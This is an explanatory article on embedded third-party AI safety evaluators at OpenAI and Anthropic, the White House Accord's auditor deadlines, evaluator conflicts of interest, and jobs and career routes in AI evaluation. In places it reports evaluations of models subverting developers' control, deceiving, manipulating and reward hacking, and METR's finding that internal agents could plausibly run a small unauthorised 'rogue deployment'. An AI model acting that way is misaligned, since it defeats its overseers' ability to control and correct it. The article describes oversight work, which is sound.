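A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring again.

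Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

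| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, data, code and records for each project |
| Scope | Broad under the September pledge: commitments, incidents, models and training | Specific questions agreed with each organisation |
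| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

The OpenAI programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request, although Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

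Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These restrictions make it harder to learn about a problem that managers don't want to discuss. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

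A more basic problem is that Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some of the worst risks come from such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company will at least see them.

### The White House Accord

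The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's voluntary pact with AI companies, may create more of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

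By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire auditors a month before having to settle the standards an auditor would check, which is an odd order. Because the standards are internal, a company could set itself an easy one, much as critics of Karnofsky's playbook feared.

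It isn't clear how much the auditor deadline will change at companies that already have outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds that plausible. If the assessments do count, a company could meet the deadline with a few short research projects, without an audit in the usual sense. The accord may matter more at companies that have worked less with outsiders.

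### Conflicts of interest

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

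Gyges's other objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor has a regulator's legal powers, and the bank can't remove the supervisor for writing a critical report. METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there, and it acknowledged in the November study that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

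The best evidence for this worry comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

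The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR says that its need for good working relationships made it less willing to fight redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These decisions may all have been sensible, but they make it impossible for readers to tell whether a company behaved well or METR was being polite.

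Some of the ties are professional. Karnofsky, METR's partner on responsible scaling policies, is now at Anthropic, and Christiano is on OpenAI's board. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

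METR protects its independence mainly by not accepting payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access and tokens (the units in which companies sell AI use). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund the organisation. In August, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help with the shortage of staff. Donor funding means that METR doesn't depend on clients' fees, but it still depends on developers for access, which an evaluator of unreleased models needs just as much.

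METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. In a November study, it reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The study came out shortly before the company's stock market debut. This is decent evidence that METR will criticise a developer on important questions, but weaker evidence that it will do so on smaller problems, where keeping the relationship may seem more important than making the point.

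The Trump White House has complained about the field's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Those links could make it easier for officials to dismiss even a correct test result, which is a problem for evaluators without legal powers because they rely heavily on people believing them.

Perhaps the strongest defence of the current evaluators is that few other people could do the job. Someone assessing AI research at Anthropic has to understand training data that almost nobody outside a frontier developer has worked with, and the people who understand it tend to know one another. A strict ban on social ties might leave the work to auditors who are independent but easy to mislead. That is a good reason to use METR now, but not to rely on it indefinitely. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief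 at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside expertise and access, according to EconoTimes. If a second team with no ties to METR could see the same evidence and repeat the analysis, its staff's social ties would matter much less.

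## How does someone enter this work and choose a role?

In late 2026, how quickly someone with the right skills could find a job depended heavily on the employer, even though few people understand frontier models well enough to check the companies that build them. According to NIST's careers page for CAISSI, updated on 30 September, none of the unit's six teams was hiring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no open technical roles in late November. But government bodies and evaluators had advertised a range of posts earlier in the year, and those adverts are the best guide to what they look for in applicants.

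### What employers asked for in 2026

In February, NIST advertised for a standards architect to draft guidelines and run working groups. Applicants needed a degree in computer science, or another degree with at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. They also needed a year of relevant experience, such as testing AI models, working with agent protocols or drafting technical reports. At the lower of the job's two grades, a doctorate or three years of study towards one could replace that year. These requirements closed the job to most people with a purely legal or policy background.

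NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), from the same month, advertises a job as an evaluator on CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team, which tests models and briefs officials. NIST did not require a degree but wanted at least a year of fairly senior work in machine learning or software engineering. It recruited for both posts under a fast-track procedure for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates".

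METR (2026) advertised in March for technical staff, mainly to run its evaluations. It wanted people who knew how frontier machine-learning research succeeds or fails and could build reliable software, but it didn't ask for a degree or a minimum number of years. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, from the summer, describes the daily work in more detail. Staff connect a new model to the software that lets it act as an agent, run it on tasks, read the transcripts closely for bugs, and then write up the results for developers, regulators and the public. According to METR's *Careers* page, applicants may face coding tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, which METR pays for.

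In August, AISI's *Expression of Interest* invited researchers and engineers to join a list for future work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour. Candidates needed hands-on experience of AI research and ideas that would still work on much more capable agents.

The EU AI Office recruits more widely, with roles for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The technology specialists would build and run evaluations and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. Lawyers need a master's degree in law and two years' experience, or a bachelor's in law and three years' experience. That experience must be in EU digital, competition or product safety law, and include hands-on work on compliance, audits or investigations.

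| Role | Advertised | Annual pay | Place of work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST standards architect | February 2026 | $85,447–$187,093 | Washington or San Francisco | US citizens |
| CAISSI evaluator | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Washington or San Francisco | US citizens |
| METR technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | Berkeley, 3–5 days a week | Any nationality; METR can probably sponsor a visa |
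| AISI technical staff | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | London, sometimes other British cities | Almost any nationality, with visa sponsorship |
| EU AI Office staff | Summer 2026 | Not stated | Brussels | EU citizens |

The bottom of METR's range is about $88,000 above the top of NIST's. But METR doesn't offer equity, and equity can be a large part of the pay at a developer. AISI adds a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary, but base salary is only about half to two-thirds of total pay. The Commission gives no salary figure. *Contract Staff Jobs*, a listings site, shows €4,449 to €5,034 a month for an IT analyst on the same grade at another EU agency, but that figure is only a rough guide to pay in Brussels.

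### Who is hiring now

Shortly before CAISSI stopped hiring, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a senior offensive cybersecurity post there, with a deadline of 24 August and pay of up to $187,093. The vacancies in AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* in late November included one for a workplace technology engineer but none for people to test models.

Of the three, the EU AI Office plans to hire the most people. The European Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, all to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. Applications closed on 8 September, but the posts depend on an EU budget that was not yet settled, so the Commission can still postpone or cancel them.

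Outside government, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 11 openings at Apollo Research and four at SecureBio on 11 November. It listed 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, counting only safety, policy and security roles. Many of the developers' 95 jobs have little to do with standards, but someone who wants to work on AI safety will find far more vacancies there.

Evaluators seem to be expanding, but there is little sign that the December deadline for hiring external auditors is the reason. In the summer, before the companies signed the White House accord, METR was already planning to run many more evaluations. It said its evaluations weren't yet fast, reliable or numerous enough to have a formal role in regulation. Companies may also be able to meet the deadline using evaluators they already work with.

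State laws may do more for hiring. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed its bill on outside safety audits in July. A Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin finds that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect. The shortage doesn't help beginners much in the short run, because the organisations that could train them are also short of experienced staff.

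### Ways in

Students have been able to enter CAISI through at least one internship. *Intern, Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes an unpaid placement from February to April 2026 on a project about security standards for AI agents. Applicants had to be US citizens, have a recommendation from a faculty member, and show that they could finish a report or thesis on their own.

Researchers can also work at NIST without becoming government employees. CAISI's Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, which has application rounds in February and August. The careers page still listed the program after the hiring stop. Another program places university staff at NIST. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), a listing from April, was for a social science graduate to help sort public comments on draft AI standards and prepare publications.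 It required a background check but didn't mention citizenship. This is one of the few technical-standards jobs open to graduates without a technical degree.

Fellowships place people in government or at think tanks, usually with funding and a mentor. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 26 openings for US policy fellowships in November. Many fellowships require an advanced degree, but some take recent graduates.

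Someone who wants to write formal standards can apply to join a committee at their national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. Committee work is a good way to learn how standards get written and to meet the people who write them, but it is mostly unpaid, so it suits people whose employers will cover their time.

Experienced engineers can often enter this work without a background in AI safety. For an infrastructure post in March, METR required eight years' experience with cloud systems and listed "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as a bonus. It pays security engineers more, at $328,000 to $579,000 in METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. Lawyers have the clearest route in Brussels. There are also jobs in private standards, and in August the Opportunities Board listed a standards researcher post at an organisation called Security Level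 5 and a post working on AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

Financial and IT auditors have a harder time entering this work, because most organizations that evaluate frontier models want people who can test the models themselves. The EU AI Office is an exception. Its technology specialists include people who audit AI systems against regulatory requirements, and it counts an understanding of audit and control systems as an advantage.

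Professional bodies now sell certificates in AI audit, such as ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit. There seems to be no published evidence that these help anyone get frontier work. NIST, METR, AISI and the Commission didn't ask for one in the adverts described above, though NIST will count IT certification towards the basic IT experience its evaluators need. A certificate may be more useful for auditing how ordinary companies manage AI, because clients there expect formal qualifications.

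### How the roles compare

| Role | Authority over developers | Access to models | Freedom to publish | Job security | Moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST standards architect | None; guidelines are voluntary | Not central to the job | Drafts are public, under NIST's name | Weak at present | Standards bodies, company policy teams |
| CAISSI evaluator | None | Some unreleased models, if developers agree | Low; the unit has stopped publishing research | Weak at present | Evaluators and developers |
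| AISI researcher | None | Several models before release | Fairly high | Depends on government funding | Evaluators and developers |
| EU AI Office staff | Can demand information and impose fines | Can require access | Low on confidential cases | One-year contracts, six years at most | Law firms, regulators, companies |
| METR technical staff | None | Deep but by invitation | High on conclusions, subject to redactions | Depends on donors | Developers and government, with conflicts to manage |

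The EU AI Office is the obvious choice for someone who wants legal power, but it offers only temporary contracts and hasn't yet shown how it will use its powers on frontier models. METR is probably better for someone who wants to see what happens inside a developer and tell the public. AISI is a good compromise for a researcher who wants early access to models and a chance to publish, and who can accept much lower pay than METR's. CAISI would be hard to recommend even if it were hiring now, because its staff can't enforce their findings or count on publishing them. A new director or law could change that quickly.

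### Career advice, and the case for joining a developer

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* recommends government work to people who suit it, partly because carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of one. It lists drawbacks including long hours, low job security and high turnover. It advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, since reaching a senior one usually takes a long time, but is more positive about the civil service for people with a lot of relevant experience. Much of the review concerns political jobs, so its advice about party ties matters less to an engineer who runs tests, though Burns's four days in charge of CAISI suggest that it still matters to whoever leads such engineers.

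The review also warns that people in government can do harm by implying that risks are under control when they aren't. That danger is especially great in monitoring, where an evaluator who has ten days to test a model and finds no problems may make the model look safer than it is.

The main alternative is to do similar work at an AI developer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". In favour, it argues that staff have better access to models, computing power and colleagues than outsiders. People who design a company's safety policies can also work directly with the people who have to follow them. For example, Google DeepMind was looking for a governance manager in August to turn outside standards into internal practice, for $188,000 to $205,000, according to the Opportunities Board.

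80,000 Hours, however, thinks most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems. Even someone in a safety role may gradually adopt their colleagues' view of the risks, or find the pay too good to give up. Its review recommends joining only if you would actually leave once you concluded the work was harmful.

80,000 Hours last updated that review substantially in August 2024, before developers began to host embedded evaluators. A few outsiders now get some of the access that once required a job at the company, which weakens the case for joining a developer. But very few of these posts exist, so the argument still holds for most people. Karnofsky's advice to go by personal fit seems sensible too, as long as fit includes how well someone would resist pressure from an employer.

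### Moving between a developer and an auditor

Auditors commonly bar their staff from holding equity in a company they audit. An engineer who leaves a developer with shares may therefore have to sell them or stay off that company's audits. Selling can be difficult if the company is private. The engineer will usually also lose any unvested shares, which they would have earned by staying longer. The 80,000 Hours review warns that governments and third-party evaluators may worry about a candidate's past at a developer, especially if the candidate still has a financial stake in it.

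Some people enter this work from AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now AISI's chief technology officer. Anyone planning a similar move has good reason to read their exit agreement carefully. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, which would severely limit an evaluator's work.

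Selling shares doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined only after the investigation had ended, but an evaluator in this position would still have to consider staying off future OpenAI work.

Moving from an auditor to a developer causes problems too, since an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Under US rules, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. AI evaluators have no common rule like this, although OpenAI requires cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. Before accepting a job, a candidate should ask how long they would have to wait before joining a developer,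 and whether they could interview at one while assessing it.

### Three invented candidates

Ana is a Brazilian machine-learning engineer with six years' experience at a software company. Her nationality rules out CAISI and the EU AI Office. METR is probably her best option, because it can sponsor an H-1B work visa outside the annual lottery, though she would usually have to enter the lottery if she later moved to an ordinary company. AISI could also sponsor her, but it strongly prefers people who can pass a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Ana should apply to METR and Apollo, which also sponsors visas, and send AISI an expression of interest. She could improve her chances by publishing a small evaluation built with Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR uses.

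Marek is a Polish lawyer who has a master's degree and has spent three years defending manufacturers in product safety investigations. He meets the AI Office's requirements for legal officers if he learns the AI Act well and his Polish and English are good enough. The European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), an advert for one such post, requires an advanced level in one official EU language and an upper-intermediate level in another. Both summer deadlines have passed, but he can register now in the EU's recruitment database, from which the Commission picks candidates. The Commission particularly encourages applications from Poland and 13 other underrepresented countries, though it reserves no posts for them. Marek would have to give up a permanent job for a one-year contract with nine months of probation. He is still the best placed of the three because an employer with real authority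 wants almost exactly his experience.

Denise is an American who has spent fifteen years auditing banks' computer systems and has never trained a model. She would struggle with METR's coding tests, and CAISSI wanted machine-learning or software experience even when it was hiring. The kind of compliance audit Illinois now requires would suit her better. She already knows how to check whether a company followed its own policy, for instance by sampling records and tracing who approved an exception. She would need a technical colleague to judge whether a test result supports the company's claim that a model is safe. Until that market develops, she could look at contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems, although much of that work has little to do with catastrophic risk. She should probably spend her evenings learning to run a model evaluation before she pays for another certificate.
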